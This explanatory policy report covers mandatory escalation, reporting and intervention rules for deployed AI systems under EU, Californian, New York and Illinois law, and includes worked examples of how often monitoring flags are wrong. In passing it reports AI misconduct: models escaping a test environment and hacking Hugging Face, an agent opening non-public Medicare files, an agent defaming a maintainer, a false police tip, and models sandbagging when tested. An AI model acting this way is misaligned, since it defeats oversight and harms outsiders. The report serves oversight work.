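# Mandatory escalation and intervention rules for flagged AI deployments

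## The parts of an escalation or intervention rule

An escalation or intervention rule specifies in advance who must be told when an AI system already in use shows signs of danger, who decides how to respond, and what that person may do to the system. Escalation means passing a warning to someone with more authority, inside or outside the company. Intervention means changing what the system can do or who can use it, and ranges from capping hourly requests to withdrawing the system completely. Other industries have long used such rules. Nuclear reactors have sensors that trigger a shutdown when readings are abnormal, stock exchanges have circuit breakers that halt trading, and drug companies pause a trial when a participant develops a worrying illness.

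The matter became pressing for AI in 2026. In June, the AI company Anthropic withdrew two models, one of them on general release, because of a US government order, which it made public in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). In July, experimental OpenAI models left their test environment and hacked into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Reason's *'AI Kill Switch Act' Won't Stop Rogue AI* (2026) describes this as one of the first breaches of its kind. After the breach, other companies disclosed that their own agents (models that carry out tasks on computers with little supervision) had also reached outside systems. General rules have been slower to arrive. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that in November an American business leaders' group was still calling for mandatory incident reporting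 and for government authority to halt the deployment of catastrophically risky models.

### Who stands where

Banner Health, an American hospital group, gives its staff an assistant called BannerWise. The assistant uses Anthropic's model Claude, which Banner gets through Amazon Bedrock rather than directly from Anthropic. Bedrock is an Amazon Web Services (AWS) service that offers models from several companies. Anthropic reports in a case study that Banner runs the model within its own AWS environment so that patient data never leave that environment.

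In this chain Anthropic is the *developer*, the company that trains a model and offers it to others. AWS is the *host*, on whose computers the model runs and through which Banner buys it. Banner is the *operator*, the organisation that runs a product on top of the model, and the nurse or administrator who types in a question is the *user*. A patient whose care goes wrong because of a bad answer is an *affected outsider*, who never touched the system and has no contract with Anthropic or AWS. (The EU's AI Act calls the operator a "deployer" and uses "operator" for a wider group that takes in the developer as well.)

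Who holds each position varies by deployment. Carta Healthcare, a software firm, also builds on Claude through Bedrock, but its customers are hospitals, and by Anthropic's account its product has to pass their AI reviews. Carta is the operator and the hospitals are the users. Sometimes one company holds two positions. On 18 July 2026, Anthropic had its model Claude Haiku 4.5 invent and perform example tasks on randomly selected web pages, and the model sent the Philadelphia police a false tip about an unsolved homicide. The episode appears in the Associated Press' *A Timeline of Developments in AI Safety* (2026). Anthropic was both developer and operator, and the police were outsiders. A rule that relies on developers to monitor their operators doesn't work in a case like that, because there is no separate operator to monitor.

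What each party can see differs from what it can switch off. The developer can change or withdraw a model for everyone, but it may know little about how a given hospital uses it, and probably even less if the data stay inside the hospital's own environment. The operator knows the setting but controls only its own product. The host controls the machines. *Deployment corrections* (O'Brien, Ee and Williams, 2023), a response plan for AI developers that borrows from cybersecurity, notes that providers of computing power may have unique leverage over monitoring and shutdown, and advises developers to agree on procedures with them beforehand. A host can also raise the alarm. InfoQ (2026) relayed reports that Amazon's security team had told the White House about the weakness in Claude Fable 5 that preceded the June order.

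All this depends on someone upstream keeping control of access to the model. Once a developer publishes a model's weights (the numbers that make up the trained model), anyone with the hardware can run a copy. O'Brien and colleagues concede that the restrictions they propose then become largely unenforceable.

### From flag to restoration

A complete rule has seven steps: flag, trigger, report, decision, measure, review and restoration. O'Brien and colleagues invented a case that goes through all seven. A company raises the hourly limit on customers' requests to its model. Agents that users had built on the model used to stall a few minutes into each hour. Now they run without a break, and they spread. Journalists then find that opposition forces have used such agents in a campaign to destabilise a small country's government.

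The news story is the *flag*, a signal that a deployed system may be dangerous. The *trigger* is the condition that starts the response, here the story's match with the security team's written playbook for users who extend a model to dangerous new uses. The team's manager makes the *report* internally, by taking the matter to the chief information security officer and calling an emergency meeting. The *decision* is to bring back an hourly limit. The *measure* is the limit itself, which applies to everyone except safety-critical customers, such as emergency services, whom the company had listed beforehand. Customers, government agencies and other developers hear of it afterwards, though a rule could instead require the company to tell an outside body before it decides. In the *review*, the company identifies the culprits and adds safeguards against a repeat. The *restoration* comes several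 months later, when the company lifts the limit.

The step from flag to trigger is easy to overlook because the two coincide in clear cases. In *Stress-testing AI incident escalation*, Gomez, Harré and colleagues (2026) drew up eight criteria for escalating an AI incident to the international level and applied them to ten incidents. Five were classed as "escalate", two as "alert", meaning that the incident warrants shared information or other support, and three as "discard", including an alleged plot to use the poison ricin. They found that a trigger works only where its terms have a usable definition and somebody holds the data it refers to. For example, on their reading of SB 53, a Californian law on the most advanced models, the unauthorised copying of a model's weights counts as a critical safety incident only if death, injury or property damage follows. The developer can see the weights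 leave but mostly cannot see what happens to them next, so a clear flag may never meet the trigger.

Review covers both what went wrong with the system and whether the decision to intervene was right. A user who loses an account cares mainly about the second question. In October 2026 a security researcher who goes by log4j reported that OpenAI had disabled the researcher's ChatGPT account for "Cyber Abuse". The researcher had published posts about gaining administrator rights on a Samsung television and denied using OpenAI's service to look for vulnerabilities. By 28 October OpenAI had not confirmed which activity led to the flag, according to Kiến Thức's *ChatGPT, Gemini và Claude có thể khóa tài khoản*, a Vietnamese report that also describes how to appeal at OpenAI, Google and Anthropic. The companies accept appeals but have published no common deadline for answering them.

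The authority to restore a system can belong to someone other than the party that stopped it. For example, several drug companies paused Covid-19 trials after participants fell ill. A company or its independent safety board could order such a pause alone, but O'Brien and colleagues note that AstraZeneca needed approval from regulators in Brazil, India, Japan, South Africa and the UK before it could continue one of its trials.

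### Mandatory, automatic, without consent

Being mandatory, being automatic and happening without consent are separate properties of a measure, though people who speak of a "kill switch" often picture all three together. A measure is *mandatory* if doing nothing is not allowed once the trigger condition holds. It is *automatic* if a machine carries it out with no human decision at the time. It happens *without consent* if it goes ahead whether or not the party whose system or access it affects agrees. One has to specify which party, since a developer may accept something that its operators would refuse.

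A lift's failsafe combines all three. When the power fails, it engages automatically, nobody in the building may choose to leave it off, and it engages whatever the passengers want. The closest equivalent in AI is a filter that stops a model from explaining how to design a new pathogen. O'Brien and colleagues would automate that step, because the text would reach its reader before a person could react.

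An escalation rule can be mandatory without being automated. An investigator in a drug trial who sees a participant fall ill must report it to the sponsoring company, which must then tell the regulator and the safety board. People carry out these steps, but they don't need anyone's approval to do so. The board or the company then uses its judgement to decide whether to stop the trial. The same rule can therefore require a report while leaving the response to someone's discretion. Under the AI Kill Switch Act, a bill before the US House of Representatives, companies would similarly have to report covered incidents within 15 days, and the Department of Homeland Security could then order a slowdown or shutdown, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026).

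Any worker on Toyota's production line may use their own judgement to halt production by pulling the Andon cord, without asking a manager. Amazon adopted the idea in customer service, where support staff can withdraw a product from distribution after reports of defects. An AI company gives its night-duty analyst a similar power if the analyst can restrict a model without an executive's approval. The analyst decides whether to use this power, and that decision overrides both managers and the operators who lose access.

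Escalation can be automatic even where no law requires it. Amazon Connect Health, an AI agent that hospitals and clinics can choose to buy to handle patients' requests, automatically passes a case to a member of staff when it detects that the case needs a person, according to the American Hospital Association's *Amazon Introduces Agentic AI for Health Care Providers* (2026). An automatic response can also do damage in some situations. O'Brien and colleagues point out that security teams sometimes leave an intruder undisturbed for a while to learn who it is and what it wants.

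When a garage mechanic finds worn brakes and advises new ones, the advice has none of the three properties, because a person acts, using judgement, and the customer can refuse. The same is true when a developer recommends an older model to a hospital and lets the hospital decide. If the hospital may refuse, someone has the discretion to do nothing, so the measure isn't mandatory and the rule can only require the developer to ask.

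### Two ways to act without the operator's consent

A developer or host can cut off an operator's access to a model against the operator's will, usually under the contract between them. In September 2025 Anthropic changed its terms of service to bar any company majority-owned or controlled by Chinese entities, wherever the company is based. Firms that had built customer service or programming tools on Claude had to rebuild on other models or look for workarounds through several clouds, and Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic blocks Chinese-controlled firms from Claude AI* noted that Anthropic had not clarified how it would enforce the ban on customers of cloud resellers. The ban was based on ownership, not on a flag about a particular deployment, but a safety cut-off would use the same mechanism. O'Brien and colleagues want developers to write such cut-offs openly into their terms, together with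 a plan for the *fallback*, the older model, other software or human staff that would take over the operator's work.

In contractual cases, "without the operator's consent" means without consent at the time. An operator who signed such terms has in a sense consented, in advance and in general, to a clause that the other party drafted. Nobody asks for its consent again when the clause is applied, and refusing then would change nothing.

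A government order works differently because it overrides the developer's consent. The US directive of June 2026 concerned access by foreign nationals to Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Anthropic publicly disagreed but complied, and switched both models off for all customers. GitHub suspended Fable 5 in Copilot the same day, according to an editor's note from GitHub (2026), so GitHub and its users lost the model even though the order was addressed to Anthropic. National Law Review's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* warned companies with Fable 5 in their products to expect interruptions even where their American staff raised no nationality issue.

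The difference matters most to an operator that wants to object. It can respond to a contractual cut-off by arguing with the developer, pointing to the terms, or switching to another provider. If the government ordered the cut-off, arguing with the developer is of little use because the developer had no choice, and the operator may have no standing in the government's procedure. Operators further down the supply chain can also wait longer to get the model back. Anthropic had Fable 5 running again the day after the Commerce Department lifted its controls on 30 June, while AWS was still working to return it to Bedrock, according to Info-Tech Research Group's *Big 5 AI Vendor Roundup* (2026). A hospital that relied on Fable 5 through the same channel Banner uses for Claude would have regained access later than Anthropic's direct customers.

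## What counts as a flag, and how often flags are wrong

The flag that led to the US order of June 2026 was reportedly a weakness that Amazon's security team had noticed in Claude Fable 5. A weakness is less conclusive evidence of harm than an injured patient, but it comes to light earlier, while there is still time to act. Anyone who writes an escalation rule has to choose which kind of sign triggers it, because waiting for proof of harm often means acting too late, while responding to early signs often means intervening in harmless systems.

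### Signs that could set off a rule

The clearest trigger is confirmed harm, such as a death or a power station failure. People rarely dispute that the harm happened, though they may dispute whether the AI caused it. But some harm is permanent, and a rule that takes effect only after someone dies can't prevent that death.

A rule can instead respond to a dangerous event before anyone is hurt, such as the theft of a model's weights or a developer's discovery that it can no longer shut down one of its systems. A near miss is an event in which something stopped the danger in time. *Designing escalation criteria for international AI incident response* (Gomez, Ball and colleagues, 2026), which contains the full stress test described earlier, gives an example from January 2026. Researchers from the security firm Wiz got into the exposed database of Moltbook, a platform for AI agents, in less than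 three minutes. They found about 35,000 emails and 1.5 million API tokens, which programs use to access one another, and they could take over agents that had permission to handle money. Little harm followed because they disclosed the hole and others contained it within hours.

A series of events can warrant a report even when no single event in it does. In January 2026, xAI's chatbot Grok produced sexualised images of people who had not agreed to them, including minors, at a peak rate of about 6,700 an hour. A rule applied to each image separately misses the problem with the tool that produced them.

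The hardest sign to use is an abnormal rise in a harm that is always present. About 500,000 ChatGPT users a week show signs of mania, psychosis, suicidal thoughts or emotional dependence, according to an incident Gomez and colleagues took from a public database. Some users of a service that large would be in distress whatever it did, so the figure alone isn't enough to decide when to intervene. In *When should an AI incident trigger an international response?*, Gomez and Machado propose that regulators first settle what baseline is acceptable, then how large or fast a change should count.

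### What three laws count as an incident

The EU's AI Act requires developers, which it calls providers, to report a "serious incident". Article 3(49), as the law firm DLA Piper (2025) quotes it, defines this as an "incident or malfunctioning of an AI system that directly or indirectly leads to" any of four results: death or serious damage to someone's health, "a serious and irreversible disruption of the management or operation of critical infrastructure" such as a power grid, a breach of EU law "intended to protect fundamental rights", or "serious harm to property or the environment".

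All four results mean that something has already gone wrong. The initial fault may be small. Hunton's *European Commission Opens Consultation on EU AI Act Serious Incident Guidance* lists misclassifications, sharp drops in accuracy, downtime and unexpected behaviour among the European Commission's draft examples. But a drop in accuracy becomes a serious incident only when it leads to one of the four results, which fits poorly with the Commission's stated aim of detecting risks early.

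California's SB 53 covers models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. AGORA's *California Senate Bill 53* (2025), an unofficial copy of the enacted law, gives four kinds of "critical safety incident" that a developer must report:

- unauthorised access to a model's weights, or changing or copying them, if it "results in death or bodily injury";
- "harm resulting from the materialization of a catastrophic risk";
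- "loss of control of a frontier model causing death or bodily injury";
- a model's use of "deceptive techniques against the frontier developer" to get around its controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to provoke this and in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk.

Only the clause on deception works without any harm.

The best-known figures in SB 53 come from its separate definition of "catastrophic risk", which is a foreseeable risk that a model will contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident of certain kinds. Developers have to assess and manage that risk. The figures affect the duty to report only through the clause on risks that materialise, and a single death caused by loss of control is reportable under its own clause. Gomez and colleagues acknowledge this at one point,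 but elsewhere they treat 50 casualties and $1 billion as the law's minimums and say that one death falls far below them, which is wrong for loss-of-control incidents.

Their reading of the weight-theft clause, given earlier, also wrongly includes property damage. Property damage appears only in SB 53's chapter on whistleblower protection, not in its chapter on reporting. If a thief used stolen weights to drain $10 million from bank accounts without hurting anyone, the weight-theft clause would not apply. The gap they criticise is therefore wider than they say.

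The *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026), a bill in the U.S. House of Representatives, would define a "covered incident" mainly by disobedience. The definition includes "sabotage of, or interference with, a lawful instruction to shut down" an AI system, and a system's "concealment of a capability, intention, or action" from whatever monitors it or can shut it down. It also includes unintended conduct that kills at least 10 people or causes at least $100 million in economic damage. Finally, it includes a "loss-of-control scenario", in which a system pursues a goal that its developer or operator did not intend. The bill gives examples of this, such as a system that gains access to its own weights, but the examples don't limit the definition. Read literally, it would cover even minor cases, such as an assistant that is asked to tidy a calendar and starts declining invitations to free up its owner's time.

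None of this counts if it happens during "red-teaming or other structured testing", where testers try to make a system misbehave. The breach of Hugging Face in July 2026 shows why this exception needs care. The models involved had started in a test environment, so OpenAI could have argued that the whole episode was part of a structured test. The government could have replied that the test ended when the models got out. The bill defines red-teaming as testing in a controlled environment, which supports the government's argument, but it leaves "other structured testing" undefined.

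Suppose that an AI system schedules maintenance at a waterworks, disregards an instruction, and a worker dies. Under the AI Act that is a serious incident. Under SB 53 it depends on whether the model is large enough and whether the developer or operator had lost control of it. Under the bill one death is too few, but disobeying an instruction in critical infrastructure may be enough by itself. Now suppose that thieves copy the weights of a powerful model and disappear. On a plain reading, none of the three definitions covers the theft until something worse happens. (The EU's voluntary code of practice for general-purpose models does treat some weight thefts as reportable.)

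### Smallpox and bank outages

The same choice comes up in older rules. Under the International Health Regulations, countries must report even a single case of smallpox, wild poliovirus, SARS or any new subtype of human influenza to the World Health Organization (WHO). For other diseases, officials answer four questions: is the event serious, is it unusual, could it spread abroad, and might it lead to restrictions on travel or trade? If the answer to at least two is yes, the country must notify the WHO, even if officials haven't confirmed the cause.

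Gomez and colleagues borrow the always-notify list for three AI events: expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, the theft of a dangerous model's weights, and a developer's loss of control over its system. An unconditional trigger works best when the sign is both rare and easy to verify. Smallpox meets both conditions, because it no longer circulates and a laboratory can confirm a case. Expert help with a weapon is harder to verify, because no similar test separates it from an answer out of a chemistry textbook. Of the three AI events, weight theft probably comes closest to meeting both conditions.

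Finance offers a model for events that are common and vary in size. The EU's Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA) classifies computer failures at financial firms by the number of clients affected, duration, geographical spread, lost data, economic impact and how critical the affected service is. An incident is "major" if it affects a critical service and crosses numerical thresholds, which include more than 10% of clients or 100,000 clients affected, a duration of more than 24 hours, effects in two or more EU countries, and a cost above €100,000. An employee on night duty can check most of these without a lawyer, but would struggle to decide whether a chatbot's answers had infringed an obligation "intended to protect fundamental rights".

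Under DORA, a firm must also treat several incidents as one major incident if they share an apparent root cause, fall within a rolling six months and jointly meet the criteria. It must check for such series every month. For example, suppose a payment app fails three times in one spring for the same reason and locks out 40,000 customers each time. No single failure reaches the threshold of 100,000 customers, but the three together do.

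For AI, Gomez and colleagues propose shorter windows, with the length depending on what links the incidents. Two failures of the same model or dataset would count together if they occurred within about 30 days. For similar uses or similar groups of victims across different systems, such as companion chatbots, the window would be about 60 days. It would be about 90 days where different companies' models independently develop the same behaviour, such as flattering users into delusions, because that takes longer to notice. A bank can find repeated outages in its own records, but an AI developer can do that only for failures of its own technology. Gomez and colleagues conclude that a central body with data from several companies would have to look for the other patterns.

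### Eight questions put to ten incidents

The eight criteria in Gomez and colleagues are a sequence of questions, which assessors applied to the Grok images. They first established that an AI system had helped cause the incident, since Grok made the images, and that its field of use was not exempt. None of the three always-notify events had occurred; any one of them would have led to immediate escalation. The incident was part of a pattern, so the assessors added up the harm from the whole series. They then asked whether the harm in any recognised category, such as injury, financial loss or privacy, had reached level 4 ("severe") or 5 ("catastrophic") on a five-level scale. They judged that it had, and escalated.

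Assessors ask three more questions about incidents that fall short at that point. They ask whether containing the incident requires action in several countries, and whether permanent damage in one country has consequences elsewhere, as when other countries' systems depend on a corrupted financial dataset. They also ask whether a near miss would have been severe and could recur in other developers' systems. A yes here leads to an alert.

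| Incident | Result |
|---|---|
| State-backed hackers use Anthropic's Claude Code to speed up spying on critical infrastructure in several countries (2025) | Escalate |
| Grok produces sexualised images without consent (2026) | Escalate |
| Moltbook's database lies open (2026) | Alert |
| ChatGPT users show signs of psychological harm (from 2025) | Escalate |
| An agent on the OpenClaw platform publicly defames a software maintainer who had rejected its code (2026) | Alert |
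| Police in India foil an alleged ricin plot, with AI's role unknown (2025) | Discard |
| The Israeli military reportedly uses AI targeting systems with little human review (2024) | Discard |
| OpenAI allegedly fails to alert the authorities to violent chats before a school shooting in British Columbia (2026) | Discard |
| Russian military intelligence runs an influence campaign in several countries (2024–2026) | Escalate |
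| The Pravda network seeds the web with disinformation for AI developers to train on (from 2024) | Escalate |

"Discard" means only that the incident called for no international response. A national rule might treat the British Columbia case very differently, because the company's own system had flagged the chats.

The sequence worked best on sudden, serious incidents with a documented chain of events. It worked less well on slow harms, because one conversation can't show whether a ChatGPT user would have become ill without the chatbot. Gomez and colleagues suggest asking instead whether a kind of interaction produces harm at a higher rate than normal. Near misses were also difficult. The Moltbook exposure scored only 2 to 3 for the harm it did, though it could have reached 4 or 5 if criminals had found the database first, and only the last question in the sequence identified it.

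The researchers draw three explanations for missed incidents from these trials and their reading of the laws. Some rules apply only after harm is confirmed, as SB 53 does with stolen weights. Some cover incidents one by one and so miss a campaign of manipulation made up of thousands of small acts. Others use legal terms that nobody can test under time pressure. Gomez and Machado's point about baselines adds a fourth explanation, which is that a rise in a continuing harm can't be measured without an agreed normal level. Gomez and colleagues also found that the severity scale lacks adequate categories for manipulation and psychological harm, so even a well-drafted threshold may be impossible to apply to them.

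The ten-case exercise is useful for finding gaps in a rule before anyone relies on it, but it doesn't measure accuracy. The same team wrote the criteria, chose the incidents and judged the results. It picked incidents to cover a range of dangers, mostly from a database that depends heavily on news reports, so the five escalations don't show how often the rule would be triggered in ordinary use. Two of the five overlap, because the Pravda entry is also part of the Russian campaign cluster. The researchers also contradicted their stated criteria when they discarded the Israeli targeting systems under a military exclusion, since the framework excludes no field of use. Another team applying the same text might well have escalated that case.

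### A worked example of false flags

Suppose that 10,000 deployments are running and 10 of them are dangerous. A monitor catches 95% of the dangerous ones and wrongly flags 1% of the rest. On average, it flags 9.5 dangerous deployments and 99.9 of the 9,990 harmless ones, so only 8.7% of its roughly 109 flags are right. This is a base-rate effect. Harmless deployments outnumber dangerous ones by 999 to 1, so even a small error rate among them produces most of the flags.

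If the rule suspends every flagged deployment and each suspension costs $2 million in lost work, stopping one dangerous deployment takes about 11.5 suspensions and costs about $23 million. The rule is worth its cost only if a correct flag averts more damage than that. In general, a measure is worth its cost when *B* > *C*/*p*, where *p* is the share of flags that are right, *C* is the cost of applying the measure to one flagged deployment, and *B* is the damage it averts when the flag is right. A rate limit that costs $0.1 million is therefore worth its cost if it averts more than about $1.15 million in damage when the flag is right.

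These results depend heavily on two numbers that are hard to know, the rate of false flags and the number of dangerous deployments:

| Dangerous, of 10,000 | Harmless ones wrongly flagged | Flags | Share right | Suspension pays above | Rate limit pays above |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1% | 109 | 8.7% | $23 million | $1.15 million |
| 10 | 0.1% | 19 | 49% | $4.1 million | $0.21 million |
| 10 | 5% | 509 | 1.9% | $107 million | $5.4 million |
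| 1 | 1% | 101 | 0.9% | $213 million | $10.6 million |
| 100 | 1% | 194 | 49% | $4.1 million | $0.20 million |

If the monitor caught 99% of dangerous deployments instead of 95%, the share of flags that are correct would rise only from 8.7% to 9.0%. Cutting false flags tenfold while still catching 95% would raise it to 49%.

Having an analyst check each flag helps in the same way. Suppose the analyst confirms 90% of the true flags and mistakenly confirms 10% of the false ones. About 18.5 flags remain, 46% of them are right, and suspension is now worthwhile above about $4.3 million. But the check takes time, and the analyst lets roughly one more dangerous deployment through. The gain is smaller if the analyst relies on the same evidence as the monitor and tends to make the same mistakes.

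The comparison overstates the case for the rate limit because it assumes that slowing a system down averts as much damage as stopping it. If a rate limit averts only half the damage, it is worth its cost when the damage at stake exceeds $2.3 million, but suspension becomes the better choice above about $44 million. This supports starting with mild measures for most flags and going straight to suspension where a disaster is plausible.

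The example also measures all damage in money and treats a small chance of a huge loss as equal to a certain loss of the same average size. It assumes that a suspension costs the same whether the flag is right or wrong, and the same for every operator, although a hospital in the middle of a night shift has more to lose than a marketing firm. Finally, it treats deployments as separate. If the flag concerns a model that all 10,000 deployments share, one mistaken suspension stops them all, at a cost of $20 billion on the same figures.

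The example counts a single round of monitoring. If the monitor ran every month and its errors were independent from one month to the next, about 11% of harmless deployments, some 1,135, would receive at least one false flag within a year. A false-positive rate of 1% is therefore hard to interpret unless the monitor's maker says whether it is per message, per account or per month.

The 1% is an invented number. Gomez and colleagues give no error rate for any misuse or agent monitor in actual use. The closest measurement they cite concerns the MIT AI Risk Repository, where a language model and human raters disagreed on severity in 20% of ratings. Those ratings covered how bad past incidents were, and the disagreement doesn't show which side was right, so the 20% isn't a false-positive rate. It does suggest that a machine's judgement of severity shouldn't trigger a suspension unchecked. Single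 cases don't establish how often flags are wrong either. In the log4j case, the researcher says that OpenAI's flag was mistaken, but an outsider can't check this without OpenAI's records. Until companies publish error rates and how they measured them, a regulator can't tell which row of the table applies.

### Who sees the signs, and who would report them

No single party sees the whole course of an incident. A developer may notice someone asking for help with a pathogen, but it won't see that person's work in the laboratory. Its own tests may also reveal little, because some models deliberately perform badly when they detect a test. An operator or an outsider may see the harm without knowing which model caused it. Gomez and colleagues report that the developer is unknown in more than a third of recent incidents in the largest public database.

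Some signs never reach a developer. According to Gomez and Machado, the Russian influence campaigns left no trace in any developer's systems, so national intelligence services and investigative journalists had to find them. The Pravda network publishes about 3.6 million articles a year, and a developer that trains on some of them sees ordinary web pages. Gomez and Machado therefore want rules to name in advance the institutions that can pass on such findings.

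For most other signs, the developer has the best data but also the most to lose from sharing it. A report can lead to an investigation, a lawsuit or restrictions on the product, while its benefits go mainly to other people. The problem is clear with near misses, which nobody outside the company may ever learn about. Under the EU's code of practice, developers mention near misses mainly as part of other reports and decide for themselves which are important enough to include. Gomez and colleagues point out that this leaves the decision to "the actor with the strongest commercial incentive to assess them as non-material".

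Penalties for not reporting may be too small to change this. AGORA's text of SB 53 caps the fine for failing to report an incident at $1 million per violation, and fines only developers whose group had annual revenues above $500 million. If a report could lead to a suspension that costs $2 million, as in the example above, a developer that considered only the money might prefer to risk the fine.

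Another approach is to make reporting less risky for those who report. Under international aviation rules, accident investigations aim to prevent further accidents, not to apportion blame, and Gomez and colleagues consider this essential to aviation's high reporting rates. The European Commission has taken a small step in this direction by giving an assurance that a report is not an admission of wrongdoing, according to act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act*. California exempts incident reports from public records requests, which protects developers' reputations but makes it harder for outsiders to learn how often reported flags are right.

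SB 53 also allows for flags that don't depend on the developer's willingness to report. Members of the public can report an incident to the state's Office of Emergency Services, and the law protects employees who work on safety incidents from retaliation if they warn the authorities of a serious danger. However, a competitor may have its own reasons for raising a flag.

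## Duties to report: who must be told, and how fast

A developer that recognises a flag as a reportable incident must also know whom to tell and by when. The EU's AI Act and laws in California, New York and Illinois set deadlines ranging from 24 hours to 15 days. These laws require escalation, but with few exceptions they allow the system to keep running while an official reads the report.

### Two duties in the EU

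Article 55 of the AI Act covers developers of general-purpose models with "systemic risk", which broadly means the most capable models. They must report serious incidents "without undue delay" to the AI Office, which supervises such models for the European Commission, and where appropriate to national authorities. The article gives no number of days, but developers can sign the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice to help show that they comply, and it sets specific deadlines: two days for a serious disruption of critical infrastructure, five for a serious cybersecurity breach such as the theft of weights, ten for a death and 15 for other serious harm.

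Article 73 covers high-risk systems, such as software that ranks job applicants. Whoever puts such a system on the market under their own name must report incidents, even if they built it on another company's model. They report to the market surveillance authority of the country where the incident happened, normally within 15 days of becoming aware of it. The EU's 2026 amendments postponed the rules for high-risk systems to 2 December 2027, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in products that already have their own safety rules, such as lifts. Article 73 has little to apply to before those dates.

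The high-risk rules also contain the clearest exceptions to the pattern of reporting without intervention. Once a national authority receives a report under Article 73, it has seven days to take appropriate measures, which can include withdrawing or recalling the system. Article 26 goes further by requiring an operator (the Act's "deployer") to suspend its use of a high-risk system, and to inform the provider and the authority, if it has reason to think the system endangers health, safety or fundamental rights. This intervention is mandatory, though the operator still has to judge whether the danger exists.

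### Three American states

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) gives developers 15 days from discovering a critical safety incident to report it to the state's Office of Emergency Services. The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* sets a 72-hour deadline and sends reports to a new office in the Department of Financial Services. *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026) calls the shorter deadline a marked departure from California's law, whose key definitions New York adopted in March 2026. The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, also known as SB 315, also sets a 72-hour deadline but requires reports to both the state's emergency management agency and its attorney general.

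| Law | Who reports to whom | Ordinary deadline | Urgent cases | Maximum penalty | Applies from |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI Act, Article 55, with the code | Developers of systemic-risk models to the AI Office | 15 days under the code | 2, 5 or 10 days under the code | €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher | August 2025; fines from August 2026 |
| AI Act, Article 73 | Providers of high-risk systems to national authorities | 15 days | 10 days for a death, 2 for critical infrastructure or a widespread infringement | Set by member states | In effect December 2027 or August 2028 |
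| California, SB 53 | Frontier developers to the Office of Emergency Services | 15 days | 24 hours | $1 million per violation | January 2026 |
| New York, RAISE Act | Frontier developers to an office in the Department of Financial Services | 72 hours | 24 hours | $1 million, then $3 million | January 2027 |
| Illinois, SB 315 | Frontier developers to the emergency agency and the attorney general | 72 hours | 24 hours | $1 million, then $3 million | January 2027 |

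If an incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious physical injury, all three state laws give the developer 24 hours to tell an authority that is "appropriate based on the nature of that incident". The laws mention police and public safety agencies but don't specify which one to tell. An employee who finds out that a model is interfering with drug pumps in a Chicago hospital must first work out whom to call. New York and Illinois require large developers to give the state three contacts, but neither law requires the state to give developers a similar list of officials.

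The deadlines also start at different moments. California counts from the discovery of the incident, so a company might argue that it has discovered nothing until its investigation is complete. In Illinois and New York, a developer has to report before it is certain. Illinois counts from when the developer learns enough for a "reasonable belief" that an incident has occurred, and New York counts from either that moment or the developer's own determination.

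Suppose that at 9 a.m. on Monday 4 January 2027 a developer learns that it has lost control of a model, which has injured a patient. The developer must notify New York and Illinois by 9 a.m. on Thursday, and California by 19 January. If the model still puts other patients' lives at risk, the developer must notify a suitable authority by 9 a.m. on Tuesday. A company that operates in all three states will probably prepare one report and work to the shortest deadline.

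A federal rule could replace some of this paperwork. Each state has a procedure for accepting compliance with an equivalent federal reporting rule. However, New York would still require a copy of every report, and Illinois would accept only a federal regime that includes independent audits. In November 2026, according to Lau and colleagues, U.S. Representative Lori Trahan was reworking a bill called the FRONTIER Act to expand incident reporting and override only state laws that are less strict.

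New York and Illinois copy California's $500 million revenue threshold for fines, but every developer above the computing threshold must report incidents. A start-up below that revenue threshold that trains a very large model must therefore report an incident, but faces no fine under these laws if it doesn't. Large developers must also send the state a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from using their models internally, every three months or on another agreed schedule. This duty applies even if no incident has occurred, so it could alert officials to a danger before anything has gone wrong.

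### What happens after the report

The state agencies must review developers' reports and may pass them on to other parts of government, but none of the three laws lets an agency order a developer to restrict a model because of what a report contains. New York and Illinois prohibit large developers from operating a frontier model without a current disclosure statement, with a penalty of $1,000 a day. The statement lists names, addresses, owners and contacts, so this rule doesn't stop a developer with a current statement from operating a dangerous model.

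The laws can compel an intervention in one indirect way. Large developers must publish and follow a safety framework that includes how they respond to critical incidents. If a developer promises in its framework to withdraw a model after a loss of control but leaves the model running, the attorney general can seek a fine. However, the developer writes the promise itself and can later weaken it if it publishes the change and a justification within 30 days. In Illinois, the duty to have a framework starts only in January 2028, a year after the duty to report.

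California's government seems to regard the missing emergency powers as a gap. *Newsom Pitches Calif. As AI Safety Leader With Framework* (Varona, 2026) reports that the state's recommendations for new legislation in November included ways for it to respond to emergencies.

None of the three state laws requires a developer to tell operators, the companies that have built products on its model, about an incident. New York and Illinois also follow California in exempting incident reports from public records requests. A hospital could therefore keep using a model for weeks after its developer had reported a loss of control to all three states.

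The breach of Hugging Face in July 2026 shows how narrow SB 53's reporting duty is. California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, opened an investigation and then subpoenaed OpenAI, according to CBS News' *California attorney general subpoenas OpenAI over incidents involving its AI models*. On 16 November he sued the company for creating a public nuisance and violating the state's Unfair Competition Law. Bonta called the breach "only one of 80 known incidents", as quoted in CBS News' *California AG sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack*. SB 53 required a report only of those that injured somebody, met its clause on deceptive models or caused catastrophic harm. OpenAI replied that the lawsuit singled it out over a problem that every major AI lab had identified.

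### The Medicare portal

In June 2026 an OpenAI agent opened non-public files on a web portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. OpenAI learned of this in August and told the Australian government on 10 September, at least ten weeks after the agent opened the files.

That delay had two parts. OpenAI took at least a month to discover the event, then another 10 to 40 days to give notice, depending on when in August it found out. A 72-hour deadline would have cut the second part to three days. A 15-day deadline might have made no difference if OpenAI learned of the event late in the month. Shortening the first part would have required better monitoring of the agents, not any of the deadlines in the table, because a developer can't report what it hasn't noticed.

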